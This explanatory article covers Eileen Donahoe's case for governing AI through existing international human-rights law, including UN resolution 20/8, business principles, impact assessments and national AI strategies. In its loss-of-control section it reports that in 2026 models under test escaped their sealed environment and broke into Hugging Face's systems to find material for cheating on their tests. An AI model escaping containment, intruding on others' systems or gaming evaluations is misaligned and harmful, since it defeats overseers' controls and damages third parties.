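# Eileen Donahoe on grounding AI governance in international human rights

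## Donahoe's career and the human-rights system behind the argument

Eileen Donahoe is an American lawyer and former diplomat who argues that governments and companies should govern artificial intelligence (AI) under the international human-rights law that states have already accepted. Donahoe and Metzger (2019) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* that "there is no need to reinvent the wheel". Companies, professional bodies and research groups have written many sets of AI ethics principles, but Donahoe thinks these have no authority over anyone who did not help draft them.

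Most of the human-rights law behind the argument dates from 1948 to 1966, decades before the web. In July 2012, when Donahoe was the US ambassador to the United Nations Human Rights Council, the council adopted a short resolution that did much to extend this law to digital technology.

### From technology law to human-rights diplomacy

Donahoe began as a technology litigator at Fenwick & West, a Silicon Valley law firm, and later earned a doctorate in ethics and social theory at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley. Donahoe's 2006 dissertation was about humanitarian military intervention, where a moral duty to stop atrocities can conflict with legal limits on the use of force. In much of the later argument about AI, Donahoe again weighs moral principle against agreed law, and favors agreed law.

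President Obama nominated Donahoe in 2009 as the first US ambassador to the Human Rights Council, and Donahoe served from 2010 to 2013. The Council is a body of 47 states, elected by the UN General Assembly, that meets in Geneva. It can appoint investigators, examine the record of individual countries and adopt resolutions, but it cannot make binding law. It mostly produces wording that states have agreed on, and a large part of Donahoe's argument since then has been that such wording is valuable.

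After Geneva, Donahoe became director of global affairs at Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation that investigates abuses. The job focused especially on internet governance and digital security, according to *Eileen Donahoe*, a National Endowment for Democracy biography. She then co-founded and directed the Global Digital Policy Incubator, a Stanford University programme on technology, democracy and human rights. The incubator's mission statement commits it to reinforcing existing human-rights and humanitarian law and working out how to apply both in digital settings. Donahoe likewise argues that AI governance should keep existing human-rights law and work out how to apply it.

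Donahoe returned to government on 5 September 2023 as the State Department's first special envoy and coordinator for digital freedom. In a statement included in *Eileen Donahoe Appointed by White House as Inaugural Special Envoy* (2023), published by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, she put AI governance first among the matters at stake. She held the post until 13 December 2024.

The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Eileen Donahoe* lists Donahoe as an affiliated scholar at the Stanford programme and vice chair of the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that supports democratic groups abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Eileen Donahoe* also lists Donahoe as managing partner at Sympatico Ventures, and the World Economic Forum's *Eileen Donahoe* describes current "work and investments" in AI alignment research and AI assurance, meaning tools and services for checking that AI systems behave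 as they should. Rules that obliged companies to assess their systems would probably enlarge the market for such services, so Donahoe now has a commercial as well as a scholarly interest in the question.

### The declaration, the treaties and the business principles

The "human-rights framework" in Donahoe's argument consists of instruments with very different legal weight. The oldest is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), which the UN General Assembly adopted in Paris on 10 December 1948. Its thirty articles include rights to equal treatment, privacy, free expression, work and an effective remedy for anyone whose rights a state violates. Everyone holds these rights by virtue of being human, whatever government they live under. But the UDHR is a declaration, not a treaty, so no state has ratified it. Lawyers regard parts of it as customary law, which binds states through their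 consistent practice, but they disagree about how much of it qualifies.

Two 1966 treaties turned most of the rights on the list into legal obligations. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as free expression, privacy, fair trial and assembly, which a ratifying state must respect and ensure for everyone in its territory and under its jurisdiction. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health, education and an adequate standard of living. Its central duty is looser, requiring a state to take steps, to the maximum of its available resources, towards realising these rights over time. Jailing a blogger for criticism can therefore breach the first Covenant immediately, but it is much harder to show that a government breached the second by letting automation destroy jobs.

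The Covenants bind only the states that ratify them. When the Council took up the internet in 2012, the United States and China, the two governments that now matter most to AI, had each ratified one Covenant and only signed the other. The United States had ratified the one on civil and political rights, and China the one on economic and social rights. Cuba had signed both and ratified neither. Enforcement is also weak. Committees of independent experts review reports from each state and, where the state has agreed to it, hear complaints from individuals, but they cannot compel a government to act on their findings.

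The Covenants do not bind companies directly, but they require states to protect people against abuse by private parties. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in June 2011 while Donahoe was there, address companies themselves. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by business, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy from both. For a company, respect means avoiding harm to people's rights and dealing with any harm in which it is involved. It should find out whom its products and operations may harm, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked, and report on it. The usual first step is a human-rights impact assessment, a structured study of whose rights a product may harm and how badly.

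All of this is voluntary unless a national law makes it compulsory. Donahoe and Metzger write that firms have responsibilities to "respect and protect" rights where their own products and services are concerned, but the Principles reserve the word "protect" for states. Under the Principles, a company that runs a social network has to deal with the harm its own service causes or contributes to, but it does not have a government's general duty to prevent abuses by others.

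Most rights in this body of law have limits. Torture is always unlawful, but a state may restrict speech or intrude on privacy if it can justify doing so. Lawyers usually summarize what the state must show as legality, necessity and proportionality. For free expression, these requirements come from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Legality means the restriction rests on a published law clear enough for people to know in advance what it forbids. The state must also be pursuing an aim the article allows: protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Necessity means the measure serves that aim and nothing milder would do. Proportionality means the damage to the right is not excessive compared with the benefit.

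Suppose a government blocks an entire video platform because one clip on it incites violence. The aim is permitted, but the block fails on legality if a minister ordered it by telephone with no law behind it. It fails on necessity if the platform would have removed the clip on request. It very likely fails on proportionality too, since millions of people lose access to lawful speech over one clip. The government bears the burden of proof on every point.

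### Resolution 20/8 and the internet

Nobody drafted these texts with computer networks in mind, and in 2012 some governments still treated online speech as a separate matter. Pressure to change that had built up over the previous year or so. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2011), La Rue, the independent expert whom the Council had appointed to examine freedom of expression, stressed that the internet helps people exercise a range of rights besides free speech. The Council then held a panel discussion, which OHCHR, the UN human-rights office, described in *Summary of the Human Rights Council panel discussion* (2012). Meanwhile, protesters in Tunisia and other Arab countries had used social networks to organise against their rulers.

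Sweden led the drafting of a resolution, with Brazil, Nigeria, Tunisia, Turkey and the United States as the other main sponsors. Donahoe represented the United States and argued for the text in public. In a State Department blog post of 25 June, ten days before the Council acted, Donahoe (2012) wrote about six young activists visiting Geneva, including Dlshad Othman, a Syrian engineer who gave people in Syria tools to communicate safely despite state censorship and surveillance. She also committed the United States to the principle that people's offline rights need protection online, in nearly the words that the Council would adopt.

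The UN Human Rights Council adopted *The promotion, protection and enjoyment of human rights on the Internet* (2012) as resolution 20/8 on 5 July 2012. The resolution's central affirmation is that "the same rights that people have offline must also be protected online". The Council singled out freedom of expression and tied it to Article 19 of both the UDHR and the civil and political Covenant. It also recognised the "global and open nature of the Internet" as a force for development, called on states to promote and facilitate access, encouraged its independent experts to take up the subject, and decided to keep considering human rights "on the Internet and in other technologies". That phrase left room for technologies the delegates were not discussing, including AI.

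The resolution had broad support. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Human Rights Council on its twentieth session* (2013) lists 79 co-sponsors in addition to the original six. An AFP story published in the Inquirer, *Human Rights Council backs Internet freedom* (2012), puts India among the opponents, along with China and Russia, but the official report lists India as a co-sponsor. China, Cuba, Russia and Saudi Arabia were Council members but did not sponsor it.

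Sydell (2012), in *U.N. Human Rights Council Backs Internet Freedom*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, relayed Donahoe's account that the 47 members "each voted" for the principle. In fact, the Council adopted the text by consensus, without a vote. At the same meeting Austria, speaking for the Council's European Union members, asked for a recorded vote on a Cuban resolution about foreign debt, which passed by 31 to 11 with five abstentions. Any member could have asked for a recorded vote on the internet text, but none did. So no government wished to go on record against the principle, though this is weaker evidence of support than 47 governments each declaring for it.

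Donahoe presented the result to reporters alongside the ambassadors of the five other sponsors. Intellectual Property Watch's *New UN Human Rights Council Resolution On Internet Rights* (2012) quotes Donahoe calling it "momentous for the Human Rights Council" and the first UN resolution to put rights online on an equal footing with rights in the physical world. UN officials agreed that it was a first, but told Reuters that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had affirmed the principle since 2003 (*UN forum backs Web freedom after Arab Spring*, 2012). Donahoe went further with Sydell, saying the outcome "almost established" human rights as the foundation for every other international discussion of the internet. In the same interview, Donahoe acknowledged that the United States itself sometimes struggled with the internet's openness, for instance over the WikiLeaks disclosures.

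Only China and Cuba voiced reservations, according to UN Geneva's summary of the day's meeting, *Council Appoints a Special Rapporteur on Belarus* (2012). China's delegate regretted that the sponsors had not fully accepted Chinese proposals and asked for attention to countries' different views on free speech and internet control. The delegate said that gambling, pornography and hacking threatened the public, especially minors, so states had to regulate. Cuba objected that most people in the world had no internet access and that a single country, plainly the United States, controlled the network. Both then joined the consensus. Donahoe told Reuters that China's decision was "a significant, important move in their thinking" and attributed it to the internet's importance for every economy. China was blocking Bloomberg's news websites that same week, after a story about the finances of the vice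 president's extended family, so its government had evidently found that it could accept the text without changing its practice.

Tunisia was one of the sponsors, and its ambassador, Moncef Baati, called the right to free expression the most important result of the Tunisian revolution. But a day before the adoption, according to the Inquirer, the independent body responsible for reforming Tunisia's media shut itself down and accused the government of censorship.

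So many governments could agree partly because the drafters deliberately left out all mention of limits on free expression. *The United Nations Human Rights Council and the Internet Society* (Seidler, 2012) describes the drafting sessions, which Nicolas Seidler attended for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet. The core group wanted a very general text that could gather the widest possible support. A few countries pressed for wording about "balancing" free expression against security and similar interests, but the drafters did not include it. The existing limits still applied, since the resolution rests on the UDHR and the Covenants. But the resolution did not settle the dispute that divides governments in practice, over when a state may block, filter or punish, so China and Sweden could both endorse the principle and still disagree about almost any particular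 website.

The resolution has no legal force of its own, but Sydell reported the law professor Susan Crawford's view that Western companies under pressure to censor abroad could cite it when bargaining with the governments concerned. In a statement on the archived website of the U.S. Mission Geneva, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton interpreted the resolution as extending beyond free speech to religion, assembly, association and privacy. The phrase "the same rights" supports that interpretation, though free expression is the only right the Council named.

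Later resolutions reaffirmed the principle but also exposed disagreements. In 2014 the Council passed a second resolution despite a Chinese amendment that Access Now called "hostile" in *Overcoming hostile Chinese amendment, Human Rights Council passes resolution affirming online rights*. In 2016 it adopted a third by consensus, with more than 70 co-sponsors, though China dissociated itself from two paragraphs, according to APC, a network of groups that campaign on internet rights. Access Now reported that the United States missed a later round because it had withdrawn from the Council, having been a core author until then. It was a sponsor again by 2021, when Sweden's ambassador, Jardfelt, introduced a new draft that built on four earlier consensus texts (*HRC 47*).

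The 2012 resolution does not mention companies, although they already ran most of the places where people spoke online. The Council had endorsed the Guiding Principles just a year earlier, yet it called only on states and its own experts to act.

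## Why Donahoe prefers human-rights law to new AI ethics principles

In April 2019 Donahoe applied the 2012 principle to AI in a *Journal of Democracy* essay with Megan MacDuffee Metzger, a research scholar at the Stanford incubator. They present no new data, but argue that AI threatens people in many ways, that the many ethics principles being written at the time cannot govern it worldwide, and that existing human-rights law can. Companies, which the Council had left out of resolution 20/8, are central to the essay.

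### The complaint about ethics principles

Much of the harm that Donahoe and Metzger list comes from AI that works as intended. Governments can use facial recognition to watch law-abiding citizens constantly, which Donahoe and Metzger say already happens in China. After employees at Google and Microsoft revolted over plans to sell AI products to governments, Google declined to renew a US government contract, and Microsoft executives asked for regulation of facial recognition.

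Well-meant uses of AI can cause other harms. Biased training data can make old prejudices seem objective, and automation may put people out of work. A platform that selects information to suit users' tastes may leave them with less real choice. In public administration, the officials formally responsible for a decision may not understand how a program produced it.

By 2019 Google and Microsoft had published AI principles, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, had started an ethics initiative. Donahoe and Metzger think these efforts raise awareness but "lack normative sway over entities that took no part in drafting them". A company in Shenzhen has no reason to follow Google's principles, and Google can rewrite them at any time, as it did in February 2025 when it dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

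Others made the same complaint at the time. Saslow and Lorenz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, objected that American and Chinese companies often dominated the ethical debate, each promoting its own idea of ethical AI. Jones (2023), in *AI governance and human rights*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, cites an inventory of more than 165 sets of guidelines and a 2020 review of 36 prominent sets. Of those 36, 23 mentioned human rights, but only five used them as a framework.

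But the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Donahoe and Metzger rely on for everything they ask of companies, are voluntary too. A company that ignores them breaks no law, and the same is usually true of a company that ignores its own ethics principles. Donahoe and Metzger object to ethics principles partly because of who writes them, and the Guiding Principles do better on this point. Governments endorsed them, and they cover every company, including those that had no part in the drafting. A campaigner can therefore hold any firm to them without first checking whether it signed up.

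The larger difference is that the Covenants place duties on states, which may oblige them to legislate when companies do not act voluntarily. No ethics code imposes that duty on a government. Jones pointed to a European Commission proposal to make human-rights due diligence compulsory for larger companies. The EU adopted that directive in 2024 and postponed it a year later, so voluntary principles can become law, but slowly. Lane, in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, finds that human-rights law on AI badly needs further clarification, especially on what private developers must do. Until a legislature acts, the complaint about voluntary ethics also applies to the part of Donahoe's framework that covers companies.

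### Four reasons for the existing framework

Donahoe and Metzger prefer the existing human-rights framework for four reasons. It puts the human person at the centre, it covers the main worries about AI, it defines the duties of governments and companies, and it has wide legitimacy.

Human-rights law gives people rights they can claim, which makes its focus on the human person stronger than the promise to put people first found in almost every set of AI ethics principles. If a welfare office cuts off someone's benefits on the advice of a computer program, human-rights law treats that person as having a grievance against the state, however well the program performs on average.

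Critics reply that this concern for the individual is too narrow for a technology that affects whole societies. Smuha, a legal scholar, addresses that objection in a 2020 paper, along with claims that human rights are too Western, too limited in scope and too abstract. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), she answers that healthy, free and educated individuals benefit everyone, and that most rights already allow for the interests of society. Her answer works well for surveillance or unfair dismissal, where an identifiable person has been harmed, but less well when a recommendation system slightly shifts what a hundred million people read, because no single reader has much of a claim.

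To show how much the framework covers, Donahoe and Metzger match articles of the UDHR to problems with AI.

| UDHR articles | Rights | Problem with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal protection and non-discrimination | Biased data and unfair machine-based decisions |
| 3 | Life and personal security | Autonomous weapons beyond human control, and a race to build them |
| 8 to 11 | Effective remedy and due process | Systems that affect people's rights without transparency or accountability |
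| 12 | Privacy | Loss of control over personal data |
| 19 | Free expression and access to information | Algorithms that moderate content or choose what users see |
| 20 and 21 | Assembly, association and democratic participation | Effects on civic groups, elections and human agency |
| 23 and 25 | Work and an adequate standard of living | Displacement of workers |

The list is broad, but it mostly shows that each problem falls under some right. How much this helps to resolve the problem varies greatly from row to row. Articles 8 to 11 rest on centuries of court practice about hearings and evidence. For displaced workers there is only the duty to realise economic rights over time, and Donahoe and Metzger say only that Articles 23 and 25 "can guide" decisions. In war, the lawfulness of an autonomous weapon depends mainly on humanitarian law, a separate body of rules. The first row also contains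 a small error, since the guarantee of equal protection of the law is in Article 7, not Article 2.

### A sentencing algorithm

Donahoe and Metzger mention that several US jurisdictions use AI in sentencing, but they do not apply the articles to a specific case. Suppose a judge receives a score that predicts whether a convicted defendant will reoffend. A private company wrote the scoring program and keeps its formula secret. The judge sees "high risk" and adds two years to the sentence.

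Article 10 of the UDHR guarantees a fair hearing, and a defendant who cannot find out how the program produced the score can hardly contest it. Under Articles 2 and 7, the court must check whether the program treats some groups worse than others. Donahoe and Metzger cite a ProPublica investigation that reported bias against Black defendants in similar software. Article 8 requires an effective remedy, which here would mean a new sentencing hearing without the score. The court has the legal duty because it is part of the state. The vendor should have studied the likely harm before selling the program and should help remedy any that occurs. A typical ethics code would also call for fairness and transparency, but it would not say who owes them to the defendant or what happens if nobody provides them.

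The same case also shows two weaknesses, the first of which is enforcement. The United States has ratified the Covenant on civil and political rights but declared that its articles do not take direct effect in American courts, so the defendant would have to argue from the US Constitution. A defendant did so in *State v. Loomis* (2016) and lost. Although the vendor kept the formula secret, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider such a score if they received written warnings about its limits and did not treat it as decisive.

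The other weakness is in the idea of equal treatment itself. Imagine two groups of 100 defendants, in which 50 people from group A and 30 from group B will reoffend. The program is equally reliable for both groups: 60% of the people it labels high risk reoffend, and 20% of those it labels low risk. To match the reoffending totals, it must label 75 people in group A high risk and 25 in group B. Of the 50 people in group A who will not reoffend, it wrongly labels 30 as high risk, or 60%. In group B it wrongly labels 10 out of 70, about 14%. People in group A who will not reoffend are therefore about four times as likely to be labelled high risk. When reoffending rates differ and the program is imperfect, nobody can equalise both the reliability of the labels and the rate at which people are wrongly labelled high risk.

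*The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* argues that this law can supply authoritative definitions of contested terms such as fairness and equality. The law does less than that in this example. Human-rights bodies generally ask whether a difference in treatment or effect has a reasonable and objective justification, and they expect the state to provide one. The court would therefore have to defend its use of the score, which it could not do while the formula stayed secret. But Article 2 doesn't specify which kind of error matters more, so a judge would still have to decide.

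It is doubtful how often a victim can get that far. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists lack of transparency, difficulty tracing the cause of a harm, uncertain liability and the lack of an effective remedy among the problems with existing protections. UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) reports that the committee called for a new AI bill and that its chair said no country yet had legislation fit for purpose. Britain has a Human Rights Act and independent courts, so conditions there are about as favourable to Donahoe's approach as anywhere. Donahoe and Metzger ask for "mechanisms of accountability", with clear consequences for breaches, but the committee's findings suggest that most of the work in their approach is building these mechanisms.

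### When rights conflict

The philosopher Cansu Canca, who founded the AI Ethics Lab, thinks the UDHR fails to guide people when rights conflict, which is when they most need guidance. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, asks whether developers should build AI tools that diagnose disease. Better diagnosis supports the rights to life and an adequate standard of living, but the tools need patients' data, which threatens privacy. If engineers can fully protect the data, building the tools is acceptable under every moral theory and the UDHR. If they cannot, and patients are dying in the meantime, the UDHR does not settle the question, because it lists these rights without ranking them. Canca would then turn to ethics. A utilitarian would look for the policy that does the least harm overall, a Kantian would ask about consent, and a theorist of justice would look at how different groups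 fare.

Jones cites Canca's article when she answers the charge that human rights are vague. She argues that weighing rights against each other is one of the things human-rights law does best, and that courts have done it for decades with the tests of necessity and proportionality. Those tests would narrow the problem in Canca's case. A hospital would need a law that allowed it to use the records. It would have to show that the tool needed them, and that records stripped of names, or records from patients who had agreed, would not be enough. It would also have to limit who saw the data and for how long. Many real disputes would end there, because the developers could have used less data.

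Canca's objection addresses only the UDHR, the least specific text in the framework, and not the treaties or the case law. Even the UDHR, in Article 29, allows limits on rights to protect other people's rights and the general welfare. But suppose the hospital has passed every test before proportionality, and it needs full records to save a few hundred lives a year. Someone must then decide whether saving those lives justifies the loss of privacy, and judges who do so are reasoning morally, even if they don't call it that. Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, similarly writes that human rights "sound like the escape hatch" from philosophical disagreement but are not.

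Human-rights law adds a procedure for settling disagreements. Canca's utilitarian and Kantian may disagree forever, but a court has to give reasons and reach a decision that the losing side must obey. That is a real advantage for governance, though it does not remove the need for ethics. Jones accepts this, calling human rights necessary but not sufficient and inviting others to add new rights or ethical guardrails. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Smuha also holds that human rights give AI governance a direction but not its components. Donahoe and Metzger go further than either when they write that AI's challenges "do not require new normative principles", a claim that is harder to defend.

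### Wide assent and poor compliance

Donahoe and Metzger put great weight on legitimacy. The human-rights framework came out of worldwide negotiation, they argue, and many governments have written it into constitutions and national regulations. Smuha's answer to the charge that the rights are Western likewise relies on the international diplomacy behind the UDHR. The vote in 1948 is thin evidence, because much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. Later ratifications are better evidence, and Jones notes that every state is now party to at least some of the core treaties. The Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI and human rights on 6 October 2026, again without a vote, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*

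A government gives up little by making an agreement of this kind, as China's assent to resolution 20/8 had shown. Donahoe and Metzger concede that no state fully complies and that governments interpret the rights in "vastly different ways". But they argue that even governments that don't believe in human rights describe their conduct in human-rights terms, and that states that break the rules risk censure.

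Censure has rarely stopped a determined government, but a country's assent to human-rights commitments can matter more at home. Once those commitments are part of national law, a court can apply them to a technology that the legislature never discussed. Jones cites a tribunal in Marseille that ruled against facial recognition at the gates of French high schools. No one could have brought that case under a company's ethics principles. But this benefit depends on judges who can rule against the state, so it is greatest where abuse is already less likely. In an authoritarian state, the legitimacy of the UDHR mostly helps outsiders who speak up for people under constant surveillance.

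Donahoe and Metzger also argue on tactical grounds that, given current politics, a newly negotiated framework for AI would be unlikely to include all the commitments in the existing human-rights framework. Governments that dislike human rights would help draft the new one and could use it to weaken commitments they had already accepted. Jones agreed four years later, citing geopolitical deadlock. The prediction is plausible, though no such negotiation has taken place.

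This argument counts much less against adding to the old commitments than against replacing them. In *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, Shany (2025), a law professor at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, considers a separate bill of rights for AI. A text that began by reaffirming the Covenants would carry less of the risk that worries Donahoe and Metzger, although negotiators could still word the new rights so weakly that governments cited them in place of the old ones.

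### Loss of control

Donahoe and Metzger spend one paragraph on the fear that machines might come to control society. They set it aside because it concerns artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds human reasoning, which "may never exist". Many people shared that view in 2019, but by autumn 2026 loss of control was near the centre of AI policy. That September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed it first among the risks of AI and called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The same month, in a speech to the Human Rights Council, UN human-rights chief Volker Türk asked for international red lines on AI, which implies he thought governments still had limits to agree on. Stanciuc (2026) reported the speech in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, as did Euronews (2026) in *UN rights chief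 warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*.

Some human-rights advocates distrust the growing focus on catastrophic AI risk. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that companies and governments increasingly treat risk as a property of the model, to be measured and fixed by technical experts, and that this leaves out questions of rights, accountability and remedy. In one of their examples, from the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find material that would help them cheat on the tests. News reports described a rogue agent. Domino and Weedon point out that people's design choices contributed to the breach, and that an independent investigation described several of those choices but treated governance as outside its scope.

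They are right that the people who set up a test are responsible for it, and human-rights law is good at keeping attention on that responsibility. But the incident also shows what an assessment of rights can miss. No customer was using the models, and few people, if any, suffered a serious violation of their rights. Judged by the harm done, the incident would rank below a biased welfare program, but it alarmed safety researchers because of what a more capable model might do in the same position. It also happened without general AI in Donahoe and Metzger's sense, so their reason for setting the problem aside no longer applies.

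The right to life gives human-rights law a starting point for addressing catastrophic AI risks. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interprets that right as requiring governments to take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. A government that believes an AI system could kill large numbers of people therefore has a legal reason to act before anyone dies. But the duty is very general. It doesn't specify what test result would require a company to stop training a model, or provide for inspectors to check. The usual remedies, such as compensation or a new hearing, are of little use after a catastrophe.

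Amodei's later proposals address these gaps more directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also pace the development of the most advanced models and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own, stronger successors. Amodei rejects a general pause. Anthropic already follows some of these measures, but its practice does not bind competitors, which is the defect that Donahoe and Metzger found in ethics principles. By asking for a law, Amodei in effect accepts their complaint. He also runs one of the companies that the law would regulate, so others have reason to examine the details closely.

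Amodei and the human-rights advocates agree more about the cause of the danger than Domino and Weedon's criticism of the laboratories suggests. He writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Human-rights law has more to offer on how a government should use any power to stop a company. In June 2026, US officials' use of export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to a new model. The officials cited national security but, as Domino and Weedon note, gave no clear process or standard of evidence. Human-rights law requires published rules and stated reasons when a government restricts speech or privacy. It does not protect training runs, but a legislature could write the same requirements into any law that slows or stops one.

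## Applying human rights to AI systems and online speech

Donahoe's usual starting point for applying human-rights law to an AI system is the impact assessment. In Stanford HAI's *Governments Aren’t Yet Serious About AI’s Risk to Human Rights* (2020), she argues governments must make sure these assessments happen, then set up institutions to reduce the risks and remedy violations. In a conversation published as *Reversing the tide on tech & democracy* (Hendrix, 2021), she said governments should assess their own uses of technology, and companies should check their products during design, development and deployment, and again once people are using them.

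### From assessment to remedy

Suppose a city housing office wants to buy an AI agent that reads each application for a subsidised flat, looks up records in other databases and ranks the waiting families.

The assessors begin by listing what the agent does and whom it affects, including applicants and the former partners and relatives whose records it opens. The rights at stake are housing (part of the right to an adequate standard of living), equal treatment, privacy and an effective remedy. The UN Guiding Principles then call for consultation with the people affected. A women's shelter might point out that families fleeing violence move often, and that software may treat three addresses in a year as a sign of an unreliable tenant.

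Next the assessors rank the harms. Under the Guiding Principles, severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. The office can restore a family's place if the agent wrongly moved it down the list, but correcting a file can't make a woman safe once a violent former husband has learned her new address from a leaked record. The office should therefore deal with the risk of leaks first, even if ranking errors are far more common. It might deny the agent access to address histories and have an officer review every low ranking. For the assessment to be more than a formality, the office must also be free to drop the purchase.

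Once the agent is running, the office checks whether these measures work and publishes what it finds. A family that loses its place in the queue needs to know that software was involved, get reasons it can dispute, and reach an official with the power to change the result. The remedy might be to restore the family's place and compensate it for the extra months of private rent.

The vendor has made many of the important choices by the time a buyer runs an assessment. Human rights by design means asking the assessment's questions while engineers are still building the product. For example, the vendor could make the agent log every record it opens so that an official can later reconstruct a decision. This logging is easy to build in at the start but often expensive to add later.

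Procurement gives a government leverage over those choices. The city can refuse to sign without an assessment, and can insist that the contract include access for independent testers, notice of software updates and a right to cancel. These terms are binding, unlike the Guiding Principles, which are voluntary. This works only for products that governments buy, and only if the city employs people who can judge the vendor's answers. Legislation can also help. Stanford HAI reported that Washington State required its agencies to set up transparency and accountability measures for facial recognition and to have the systems tested for racial bias, though privacy advocates thought the law too weak.

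In an essay on the future of internet governance, Donahoe complained that many technology companies were still unfamiliar with human rights and that too few carried out serious assessments. AI agents have since made such assessments harder. Yang (2026), in *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments*, reports a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, campaigners and academics concerned with privacy and free expression. In that discussion, Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law argued that a single assessment may not be enough for an agent with memory. The agent gathers scattered details over time, infers others and gains access to new tools, so a person's initial consent may not cover what it does later. In the housing case, the office would have to repeat its assessment whenever the vendor connected the agent to another database.

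### What governments wrote in their AI strategies

Donahoe's Stanford incubator and the digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital examined whether governments were planning anything of this kind. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2020) reviewed strategies that governments had formally adopted before 1 January 2020. Donahoe is not an author, though she is thanked in the acknowledgements. Metzger co-wrote the 2019 essay with her, and the review repeats that essay's four reasons for preferring human-rights law.

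The reviewers covered 29 national strategies and two regional ones, from the European Union and the Nordic-Baltic states. They left out Poland's because they could not get an English translation. They looked for explicit references to human rights, for ethical or "human-centric" alternatives, for particular rights and for concrete commitments. They also interviewed seven human-rights defenders and experts on AI governance.

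Most strategies mentioned human rights, but usually in passing. India's was the only one from outside Europe to do so. Denmark and the Netherlands went into some depth. Several Asian governments wrote of ethical or human-centric AI but rarely defined the terms. Privacy was the right mentioned most often, followed by equality. Very few of the governments that gave detailed plans on other subjects explained how they would protect rights.

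Mentions of human rights in a government's AI strategy are a poor measure of its conduct, as Bradley and colleagues acknowledge. Russia's strategy requires the protection of human rights. Some European strategies don't mention them, and interviewees suggested that those governments took human rights for granted.

The review makes six recommendations. Governments should:

- address human rights throughout the strategy, not only in a section on ethics;
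- commit to specific steps;
- create incentives or requirements for agencies and companies;
- provide ways to complain and obtain a remedy;
- promote human rights in regional and international talks on AI;
- bring human-rights experts and affected communities into the drafting.

For a second edition, Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger (2021) extended the review to more than 40 strategies adopted before 1 March 2021, and their main findings did not change. In a new regional chapter, they report that Argentina, Colombia and Uruguay stressed human rights, while Mauritius, the only African country with a comprehensive strategy, barely mentioned them.

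Donahoe told Stanford HAI that the review was meant to remind governments of their existing commitments. Most of these governments had already mentioned human rights but had planned nothing specific.

### Contact tracing

Donahoe applied human rights law to the first months of the pandemic in *The COVID-19 Test of Democratic Governance* (The American Interest, 2020). She thought governments could justify digital contact tracing, which uses phones to help identify people who have been near an infected person. But she complained that most democracies had neither explained their measures properly nor limited them.

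Donahoe writes of "derogation" from civil liberties, but in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights the word means suspending rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. A state must officially proclaim such an emergency and notify the other parties. A tracing app would normally need to pass only the ordinary tests of legality, necessity and proportionality.

Legality is the easiest requirement to meet, since a legislature could name the agency in charge, the data it may collect and the date its powers end. Public health is also a permitted aim.

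Necessity is harder to establish, because the government would have to show that the app finds contacts whom human tracers would miss and that nothing less intrusive would work. By mid-2020 a less intrusive design existed, in which phones could exchange random codes over Bluetooth and warn their owners of a risky contact without giving the state a record of anyone's movements. A government that wanted a central database of locations would have needed to explain why that design was not enough.

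Proportionality depends largely on what else the state can do with the data. Donahoe lists the safeguards that democracies should have added: an end date, collection of only the data needed, use only for public health, separation from police, immigration and commercial databases, and independent oversight. Singapore's experience supports her view. Officials there promised in 2020 to use the data only for contact tracing, then disclosed in January 2021 that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. That access made the app harder to justify than the one people had agreed to install. Parliament later restricted police access to serious crimes.

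Donahoe praises South Korea, where millions of people voluntarily downloaded tracing apps from private developers, and Taiwan, which required arriving travellers to install an app that helped enforce a 14-day quarantine. But South Korean officials also traced people through phone-location and card-payment records, which is far more intrusive than a voluntary app, so the country is a better example of effective tracing than of restraint.

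The three tests work well for contact tracing because a public authority runs a defined system for a limited time, and epidemiologists can measure whether it helps. They are harder to apply to disputes over online speech, where a private company usually makes the decision, often within minutes, and nobody can measure what one false post does to an election.

### Disinformation, deepfakes and elections

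In 2017, Donahoe criticized Germany's new social media law, NetzDG, in *Protecting Democracy from Online Disinformation Requires Better Algorithms, Not Censorship*. The law required platforms to remove "evidently criminal" content within 24 hours and allowed fines of up to €50 million. Donahoe objected that it gave private companies a judge's job, encouraged them to delete lawful posts, and weakened the principle that platforms are not liable for what users write. Within two weeks, members of Russia's parliament proposed a similar bill that cited the German law as its model.

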